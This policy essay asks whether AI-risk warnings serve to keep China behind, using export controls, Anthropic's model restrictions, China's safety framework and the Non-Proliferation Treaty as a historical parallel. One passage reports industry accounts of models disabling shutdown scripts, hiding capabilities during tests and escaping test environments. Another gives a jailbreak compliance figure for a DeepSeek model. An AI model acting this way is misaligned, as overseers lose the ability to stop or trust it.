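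An American company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The US government draws this distinction because it can punish an American owner more easily, and it has evidence of diversion. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But the rule will also tend to make companies in the five countries rent data centre capacity from American companies when they might have built their own. None of the five countries is at the frontier, and a licence requirement is a much more tangible obstacle than anything in the summit declarations they have signed. Their governments would have a stronger case for complaining of lock-in over this rule than over any speech about catastrophe.

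### Models

Governments and companies can also restrict the finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model could find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025. Most Americans had no more access than foreigners did. Repairs to a free browser protect people everywhere, but a Kenyan bank outside the programme could not use the model to check its own software.

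In June Anthropic began selling a limited version to the public as Fable 5 but continued to restrict the more capable Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity fears, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. On 12 June, days after Fable's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

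The department authorised release to certain trusted partners and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then, companies abroad had learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

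A rule based on nationality makes sense as a protection against misuse by a hostile government or a foreign hacker, but much less sense as a protection against loss of control, because a model that escapes from an American user is just as hard to stop. The directive was also a crude way to deal with either danger, because it treated a British hospital and a Chinese army laboratory alike.

Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, found it odd that the pause Anthropic had called for a week earlier might have come from the White House, but the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. Anthropic also objected to how the government had handled it. If the company had warned of danger to restrain its competitors, the plan backfired, because officials used the danger as a reason to restrain Anthropic.

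| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it restricts | Stated ground | Does it restrict Americans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls since 2022 | Purchase of advanced AI chips | Buyers in China | National security | Only as sellers |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | Everyone except selected partners | Risk of cyberattacks | Yes |
| Directive of June 2026 | Use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | All foreign nationals | National security | Not by its terms, but Anthropic shut everyone out |
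| Rule of November 2026 | Rented computing power, and chips for five more countries | Chinese companies and non-American buyers | Stopping companies getting round the controls | Mostly exempt |

### Anthropic's argument for keeping a lead

On 14 May, four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its case for keeping China behind in AI. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, so American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic prefers the first, and writes that it may be possible to "lock in" such a lead if the United States and its allies act now. Critics can cite that wording as direct support for their suspicion.

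The argument rests on computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its better models help build the next ones. If this is right, an advantage in chips keeps growing on its own, and even a temporary restriction could leave China behind permanently. Anthropic offers this as a reason for optimism, but a Chinese official would find it alarming.

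Most of the paper is about the Chinese Communist Party, which Anthropic fears will use AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. The paper also gives safety as a reason for the United States to hold a long lead. When Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them carefully, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would ease that pressure. Anthropic also thinks China will engage more productively on safety if the United States is far ahead.

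The first part of this is plausible. Trump gave almost exactly this reason in September for not wanting new guardrails on AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a lead over China would not ease the pressure American companies put on one another. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, a few American laboratories share the frontier, and they would have the same reasons to hurry as they have today. The paper also does not say that anyone would use the lead to slow down. The lead is still growing in the good scenario, but it would shrink if a company used it for careful testing. Amodei addressed this only in September, when he proposed that American companies slow down by the length of their lead.

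It is harder to believe that Beijing would become more cooperative as it fell further behind. A government with little hope of catching up has more to fear from an agreement that makes the ranking permanent. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, such a state may race even though it agrees about the danger. Anthropic might answer that a country so far behind has to accept whatever terms it can get, and it does write that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms". But that argument relies on pressure and does little to reassure the other side.

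Anthropic also wants Washington to promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese companies do not gain footholds abroad. In the paper's good scenario, Chinese AI firms have no real share of the world market outside a few autocracies. Anthropic argues that whoever supplies a country's AI gains influence over it, which is true of American suppliers too. But promoting exports would not make an AI system easier to control. This proposal supports the accusation better than anything else in the paper, because Anthropic would profit directly and the safety argument does not require it.

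### What the leaders have given up

A company or government that means its warnings should be willing to lose something over them. Export controls have cost American firms chip sales to China, but those losses fall on Nvidia and its competitors, while the loudest warnings come from companies that buy chips. Anthropic supports the controls but sells no chips, and it may even benefit if fewer customers compete for Nvidia's supply.

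Anthropic refuses to sell to some customers. It accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the restrictions on American models, which they would not need to do if they could buy access openly. But a company that did not believe its own warnings would also refuse to sell to these laboratories, since they might use the model's answers to train a competitor.

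The limited release of Mythos Preview is better evidence. Anthropic kept a finished model from most of the customers who wanted it, even though another company might have released something similar in the meantime. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, the partners could still use it, and a limited version went on general sale about two months later. The earlier worked example assumed a 0.1 probability that a leader who knew there was no danger would hold back a model. For a restriction this mild, 0.3 seems more reasonable. A lagging state that initially put the chance of real danger at 0.2 should then raise it to 0.43, rather than to the 0.69 given by the earlier assumption.

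Anthropic lost all sales of its two newest models under the June directive until it could restore access. The loss is not evidence that its warnings are sincere, because Anthropic had no choice.

Pausing training would be the most convincing sacrifice, but Amodei's plan left any slowing to later agreements. Whether the companies have slowed since September is hard to judge from their product releases. A laboratory that cut back in September could still spend the autumn releasing models it had trained in the summer, and a gap between releases could be due to a failed training run or late chips. Outside evaluators could find out, provided Anthropic gives them the access Amodei promised and lets them publish their findings. Until then, Ma Jihua's prediction that no company will slow down is untested.

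### Why restrictions on a rival prove so little

A government that thought AI might kill millions of people, and thought its rival careless, would try to keep advanced chips away from that rival. So would a government that thought AI was safe and wanted to dominate the industry. If both are about equally likely to impose chip controls, a lagging state learns almost nothing from them about which kind of government it faces. Yet American officials cite the controls as proof that they take the danger seriously, and Chinese critics cite them as proof that the danger is a pretext.

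The details of a restriction are better evidence of a leader's motive than the fact that it exists. A leader afraid of the technology would restrict dangerous models regardless of who was using them, and would relax the rules for a foreign company that could show it was careful. A leader afraid of competition would restrict companies by nationality and exempt its own. The limited release of Mythos Preview fits the first description fairly well, while the chip rules, which exempt American buyers in Malaysia and Brazil, fit the second.

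A third possibility, probably the right one for Washington, is that American officials sincerely fear what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone with that fear would restrict by nationality without seeing it as protectionism. But because the fear is of China, a lagging state should not count it as evidence that AI could escape human control.

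Domestic regulation is a better way to tell the two fears apart. The most capable systems are in American laboratories, so a government that feared loss of control would begin there. Trump has rejected a slowdown and was reluctant to add guardrails. By this test, the American government is trying to stay ahead and is not much moved by the warnings. Amodei does better, since by the end of November he was asking Congress for limits that would apply to his own company. The accusation treats the two as partners, with Amodei frightening the world while the government shuts other countries out. But the government started shutting them out before the warnings became common, and would probably continue if the warnings stopped.

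### What Chinese regulators are afraid of

On 14 September 2026, the day China's Foreign Ministry warned against fear-mongering, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can predict and control. The framework also calls for international norms for catastrophic risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

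TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drew up the framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework came out two days after Amodei's essay, too soon to have been written in reply.

One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that noticed they were in a test and hid what they could do, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems. American companies cite much the same incidents when they warn of loss of control. TC260 attributes them to industry reports, not to its own tests. The passage is therefore good evidence that Chinese regulators believe the reports, but it does not independently confirm them and so does not refute the claim that Americans invented the danger.

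The same document accuses unnamed countries of using technological monopoly and export controls to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global supply chain. It lists this among the safety risks, a few paragraphs after it mentions the models that would not shut down. The document evidently treats fear of AI as compatible with resentment of American controls. It complains about the restrictions on chips but never suggests that anyone exaggerates the danger to justify them.

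They also criticise open-source models, because users can strip out the safeguards and developers cannot fix every copy after release. Chinese companies are known for such models, and China's government promotes them abroad. People who believed only what suited their country would probably have left this criticism out.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, already considered the possibility that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, according to the China Media Project (2024), a research group that follows Chinese media and politics. The second version, in 2025, said more about catastrophic risks. It proposed that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of their training data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the passage on these weapons perhaps the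 most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government that AI training takes in dangerous knowledge. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the framework's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported.

China also has a body for this work, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several research institutions. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a group of well-connected Chinese experts who, after Bletchley, wanted an organisation that could discuss frontier risks with foreigners and still fit into Chinese politics. Carnegie finds that experts who appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe have gained standing through the association. It also credits Western warnings, including a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, with making AI safety a respectable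 subject for Chinese policy. If so, the warnings persuaded at least some people in a lagging state. But a government that only wanted a say in international talks on AI would also set up an organisation to talk to foreigners.

### How far the rules bind anyone

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. It also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and according to Carnegie's account, safety does not rank above growth either. A government can write about humans losing control of AI in a voluntary document without delaying any products.

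China has been much stricter about what chatbots say. Its binding rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as readily as for AI escaping human control. TC260 lists illegal output among the risks of AI models, and in China that includes a good deal of political speech. Counting how often Chinese officials mention *anquan* would therefore greatly overstate their concern about catastrophe.

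Censorship does not obviously explain the passages on shutdown and self-improvement. The difference in legal force reveals more, because companies must obey rules that protect the Party's authority but receive only advice on threats to human survival. One explanation is that the regulators think catastrophe is real but distant. Another is that they hold the belief as long as it requires little sacrifice, as one would expect of a motivated belief. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a third, that China hopes to make frontier AI safer through good testing and so avoid heavy regulation.

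In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Yet according to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper also reports a test by a US government centre in which DeepSeek's model R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

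Anthropic competes with these laboratories and chose the figures to support its case for a lead. The DeepSeek model dates from 2025, and a laboratory may run tests without publishing them, especially if the results would interest a bomb-maker or a foreign government considering sanctions. Still, 3 out of 13 is a poor record for an industry whose leaders had promised to take safety seriously, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by the choice of test. Chinese companies seem to treat catastrophe as somebody else's problem. Many American companies would probably do the same if customers and journalists did not ask about it.

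### Turning down chips

China's suspicion may be harming it in another way. China has been free to apply for H200 chips since January, and its laboratories badly need computing power. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Yet Bessent reported in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and guessed that China was many years behind in that effort.

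A country that believed the United States would use its chips as leverage might refuse them even if this slowed its AI down for years. Such a refusal would be good evidence that its fear of dependence is sincere. But China's low orders for the H200 could have other explanations. The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier chip, the American conditions are inconvenient, and until November Chinese companies could rent better chips in Southeast Asia. Bessent also has an interest in showing that American policy has not helped China. The rule of 19 November made renting abroad harder, so if Chinese companies still order few H200s, fear of dependence will look like the better explanation.

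Anthropic also says that the people in China who call export controls futile are mostly officials and state media, while executives say that the controls hurt. If that is accurate, the officials are posturing to persuade Washington that the policy is pointless and should be dropped. They may still be sincere when they call the controls an attempt to hold China back, and they may play down the damage because they believe this.

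### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Brookings, also an American think tank, adds that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. It looks as if China was treating the danger as something to trade for chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers the milder explanation that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate. Carnegie wants Washington to keep rejecting any exchange of chips for safety promises.

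When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart official dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one, and argued that they should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Later in May, Xiao accused Amodei of protecting his company.

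In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at its end the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. As quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), their statements match almost word for word, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

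Bessent expected the next round to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The new chip rule came into force the same day. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the military agreement.

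The Chinese side accepted all this even as the export controls tightened. In 2024 it had wanted the controls lifted, so a government that saw the danger only as a bargaining chip might have walked out. It stayed, which suggests that it wanted something else from the talks. It may have wanted protection against an accident or a misunderstanding, or been thinking of its exports, since the two governments were also discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods.

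So far neither government has given up anything of value. They have not limited training or promised to delay a model, and both would want to keep humans in charge of their armies anyway. The incident channel could be more demanding, because a government that used it would have to tell its main rival that one of its AI systems had gone wrong, possibly before its own public knew. An insincere government would be tempted to keep quiet. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

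## Historical record: the dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

No country that accuses the United States of using AI warnings to stay ahead has yet caught up or released its internal papers. The dispute over nuclear weapons is old enough that some accusers have caught up and some internal papers have been released. China and India accused the nuclear powers of protecting a monopoly and later tested bombs of their own, while Brazil and Argentina made much the same accusation and never built one.

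The dispute is over the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

### Two classes of member

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a bomb since.

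Non-nuclear members promise not to make nuclear weapons, accept them from anyone or seek help in making them. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five recognized nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons or help others to get them, but the treaty does not oblige them to accept inspections of their own facilities.

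In exchange, the non-nuclear members receive two promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits countries with the technology to share it, taking the needs of poorer regions into account. In Article VI, all parties agree to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and an early end to the arms race.

Critics object to the treaty's unequal obligations as well as its cut-off date. A non-nuclear state's duty begins when it joins, and inspectors can catch it in a breach. Article VI has no deadline or inspectors and requires only negotiations, which can fail whether or not the parties act in good faith. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that many non-nuclear states called the treaty unfair and discriminatory when it was new, and that Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

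The inequality is also hard to remove. Any amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each can veto a change to the cutoff date that gives it that status. The other members had some leverage because the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue it. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely.

One of the benefits promised to non-nuclear states, under Article V, was cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The idea proved impractical, so these states gained nothing from the promise. A country that accepts limits in return for a share in a new technology may likewise receive something of no value.

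Defenders of the treaty can reply that the alternatives were worse. The five nuclear powers would not have disarmed in 1968 whatever the treaty said, and a treaty that let every other country match them would have defeated its purpose. Most governments seem to have accepted this. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, according to a roll-call published by the IAEA. 21 countries abstained, 13 of them African, but far more voted in favour.

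The votes were a poor guide to what governments would do. South Africa voted for the treaty, then secretly built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining in 1991. Brazil and Argentina, which abstained, never built a bomb.

| Country | Position in 1968 | First test | Joined the NPT | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Denounced the treaty from outside the UN | 1964 | 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state | Defends the treaty |
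| India | Abstained | 1974 | Never | Still objects, but seeks entry to a related suppliers' club |
| Argentina | Abstained | None | 1995 | Member in good standing |
| Brazil | Abstained | None | 1998 | Member, and still presses the five to disarm |

### China joins the monopoly

In 1946, Mao Zedong told an American journalist that the atom bomb was a paper tiger that American reactionaries used to scare people. He was still using the phrase in the late 1950s, although his government had decided in January 1955 to build a bomb. In 1956, he told Party leaders in an internal speech that China needed one to keep others from bullying it.

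Mao belittled the atomic bomb in public and badly wanted it in private, so his dismissal looks like a strategic posture. This is slightly uncertain because he also meant that bombs alone do not decide wars, and someone can believe that and still want one.

China had better grounds for its separate accusation of monopoly. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb but broke off that help in 1959, citing its talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. China called the treaty a fraud and accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their monopoly.

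The test ban set the same rules for every country but affected them differently. The three powers had already learned what they needed from years of testing above ground, and they could continue underground. A country new to testing would find underground tests much harder, and China's first test, in October 1964, took place above ground.

Chinese leaders were also right to suspect that the Americans had them in mind. American archives show that in July 1963 President Kennedy instructed his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, viewed ways of limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development, and whether he would act against it himself or accept American action. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. The test ban also had an honest purpose, since it ended most of the radioactive fallout that was turning up in milk and children's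 teeth.

China's behaviour after it caught up is harder to interpret. It had tested a bomb early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, so from 1968 it could have joined the NPT on the same privileged terms as the United States. A government only bargaining for status would presumably have joined. China instead kept denouncing the treaty and stayed outside it for 24 years.

China lost little by staying outside the treaty, and it remained free to help friendly countries with nuclear weapons. According to American intelligence, it gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design in the early 1980s. The treaty had become no fairer by the time China joined in 1992. But China was trying to recover from its diplomatic isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and France was joining too.

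China has since taken the leaders' side. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of nuclear technology, and it has opposed India's entry partly because India has not signed the NPT. China stopped objecting to the nuclear monopoly once it was part of it, which suggests that much of the objection was either a pose or a belief China held because it was convenient. The change may also reflect a turnover of officials. Most of those who joined the treaty in 1992 were not the people who had denounced it in 1968, and they may never have shared Mao's view.

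### India's objection and India's bomb

India objected to unequal nuclear rules long before it had a bomb to defend. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and India signed the 1963 test ban as soon as it opened for signature. During the NPT negotiations, Indian diplomats insisted that the countries with nuclear weapons also give something up. In 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted this principle, calling for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations".

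In private, Indian leaders worried a great deal about China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri explored a nuclear guarantee with the British in 1964. In 1967 his successor, Indira Gandhi, sent a senior official, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Washington and other capitals to seek security assurances. Jha came home without a firm commitment. Indian diplomats also raised security in public, so they were not hiding it behind the talk of fairness. But these efforts suggest that a reliable guarantee might have softened India's objection even if the treaty had stayed unequal.

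In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Western governments concluded that they had been too generous with their technology, so they set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India then spent more than three decades largely cut off from foreign reactors and fuel. That was a real sacrifice, but India also kept the option of building an arsenal, so it does not show that India acted on principle alone.

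In 1988, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed a plan to the UN to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010, under which India would have stayed unarmed. The nuclear powers did not take it up. By most accounts, Gandhi authorised work on deliverable weapons the following year. His actions are consistent with a sincere belief in equal disarmament, but also with having expected the refusal and wanted an excuse to build weapons.

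In 1996 India refused to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests by every country, although it had asked for such a ban for four decades. Its negotiators said that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and would let the five recognized nuclear powers go on improving their weapons by other means. This complaint was reasonable, because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could feed the results into computer simulations, while India had carried out one. But most of it had been just as true while India was asking for the ban. The difference was that India now wanted to test again, which it did in May 1998.

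That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the indefinite extension of the NPT had made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent. He asked why nuclear weapons should make five countries safer but become dangerous in Indian hands.

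Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton just after the tests instead emphasised the threat from China, a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962 and helped Pakistan get the bomb. The letter was confidential until an American newspaper published it, but it was still meant to persuade, and an Indian leader who wanted American sympathy had good reason to mention China. Together with Jha's mission three decades earlier, the letter suggests that fear of China did more than resentment of the treaty to produce the Indian bomb.

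In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspection. Indian officials had long described the group as a means of denying technology to developing countries, but in 2016 India applied to join and help run it. India still rejects the NPT, which would admit it only if it gave up its nuclear weapons, so nobody knows what it would say about the treaty if it could join and keep them, as China did.

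On balance, India's accusation looks more sincere than China's, because Indians made it at home and abroad for decades and suffered for it. But India's reversal in 1996 looks like motivated belief, because India began to scrutinise a rule that applied equally to all countries only when that rule constrained it.

### Brazil and Argentina sign without changing their minds

The closest nuclear counterpart to today's accusation about limits on AI came from Brazil. In a 1972 journal article, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, the country's ambassador to Washington, described a "freezing of the international power structure" and treated the NPT as one of the ways strong countries kept others in their place.

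Brazil's government insisted in public that it wanted nuclear explosions only for civil engineering. But according to minutes of Brazil's National Security Council from October 1967, President Artur da Costa e Silva told colleagues that they would not call the devices bombs, but artefacts that can explode. He may have believed the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair and also wanted the weapon it forbade.

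Argentina and Brazil both learned to enrich uranium, a process that makes fuel for reactors and, if taken further, material for bombs. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987, after secret work by the armed forces. Neither had accepted inspections of its enrichment plants. By then civilians were replacing the generals in both countries, and the presidents began inviting each other to visit their nuclear sites. In 1991 the governments set up a joint agency to inspect both countries' plants under the same rules.

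Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT soon afterwards, Brazil only four months after India's 1998 tests. The treaty still divided its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states, as it had in 1968. But each country no longer feared that the other would build a bomb, and both now wanted foreign technology and investment. Their joint agency also gave them inspectors who did not work for the powers they distrusted.

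Brazilian officials continued to consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty unequal after Brazil joined it. Brazil still declines the more intrusive inspections that most members have accepted, and in 2017 it signed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. A country that is behind can therefore accept a safety agreement without first giving up its suspicion.

### The accusers were largely right about motive

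In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. It has used treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action, on both friends and enemies. Gavin says its aims were to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action. The second aim closely matches the accusation, because a country with a bomb is much harder to threaten or invade.

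Gavin does not think generosity drove American nuclear policy. *Article Review Forum 68*, a scholars' forum introduced by Maddux (2017), quotes a passage saying that Washington was not acting to provide global security, though this might be a welcome by-product. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin has charged that one of Amodei's aims is to hold China back, and the same charge would be roughly correct if made about American nuclear policy.

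Some scholars describe the NPT as a grand bargain that most countries joined willingly, and others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the regime involves collusion, using a game-theoretic model in which the treaty has to be both a bargain and a cartel.

Suppose a superpower would commit up to 100 units of resources to keeping the number of nuclear states small, and stopping one determined country takes 10. If thirty countries want the bomb, stopping them all would take 300, and the superpower will not try. But suppose 25 of the thirty would rather live without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too. The superpower then has to stop only five, which takes 50. The 25 keep their promise not to build the bomb because they expect the superpower to stop the other five, and it has the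 resources to do that because it doesn't have to stop the 25 as well.

Each superpower also needs the other's help. If Washington punished an ally for seeking a bomb while Moscow did nothing, the ally might turn to Moscow. Coe and Vaynman document how the two superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the NPT, and find support for the model in data on how both reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They trace the collusion to the superpowers' bad experiences with allies. France became harder for Washington to manage once it had the bomb, as did China for Moscow.

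Leopoldo Nuti, a historian writing in the same forum, finds this too narrow. Nuti sees the decisive change as the Soviet Union's ability, by the 1960s, to strike the United States, which meant both countries had to prevent a war and settle the situation in Europe. The main Soviet worry was West Germany. Nuti also thinks that both governments put non-proliferation aside when it clashed with larger Cold War aims.

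The two accounts disagree about causes, but neither supports the idea that the superpowers designed the treaty to hold back poor countries. The countries they worried about most were often rich and often their own allies. China and India were right that the superpowers wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers, but less justified in seeing themselves as the only targets.

The trade in nuclear technology worked similarly. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, treats the spread of the bomb as the result of dealings among sellers, buyers and countries trying to stop the sales. When sellers compete, more of the technology spreads. A cartel of suppliers prevents this. Gheorghe warns that the conditions that limited this competition may be eroding.

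American enforcement was also uneven. The forum discusses research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which went ahead with weapons despite American pressure. Washington then tried to persuade all three to hide their weapons and not to test them. It did more than its critics had assumed, but less than it might have done against countries it did not need. Around the time of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would set the matter aside for now. An outsider could fairly conclude that the United States applied the rules less strictly to its friends.

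### What countries without the bomb gained

A treaty that serves the nuclear powers can still benefit the countries it restricts. Most countries have more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from lacking their own. If Argentina had tested a bomb, Brazil would probably have followed, and both would have been poorer and less safe. The treaty lets each country give up the weapon with some confidence that its neighbours have done so too.

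*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Supporters credit the inspections, which reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing and make cheating harder. But the record alone cannot show that the treaty was the cause, because most members may never have wanted a bomb.

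CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Some countries joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted the bomb but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or in return for technology. In others, a later government regretted its predecessor's signature but found it too risky to withdraw. All three kinds look the same in the data, because a government that wants a bomb will hide it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

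Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to belong to the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and then paired members with non-members that looked very similar. If the two differ only in membership, any difference in their behaviour should be due to the treaty. They estimated that a country had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year if it was outside the treaty, and a 1.14% chance if it was a member.

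That is a ratio of almost six to one. The pairing cannot rule out that members were already less interested in the bomb in ways that were hidden, which would shrink the gap. CSIS reports that this hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The treaty therefore probably restrained some countries and made their neighbours safer, even if the superpowers were mainly looking after themselves.

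### Whether broken promises weaken support

The accusers also predicted that others would stop cooperating if the five kept their weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures do not test this prediction because they compare members with non-members, rather than periods of fast and slow disarmament. Scheinman (2021) describes treaty members as split into rigid camps. Some take slow disarmament as proof of bad faith, while others blame it on poor relations between the great powers.

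Jeffrey Knopf assessed the question in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013). He collected the arguments on each side under five headings (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology) and asked when each would hold. He did not run a statistical test.

Sceptics say that countries seek the bomb for security against regional rivals, so American disarmament makes no difference. This may be true of many countries, but India's rival was China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty. Knopf found that each side's arguments show the limits of the other's, and concluded that disarmament and non-proliferation are linked only in some cases. He expected renewed disarmament to have a modest overall effect.

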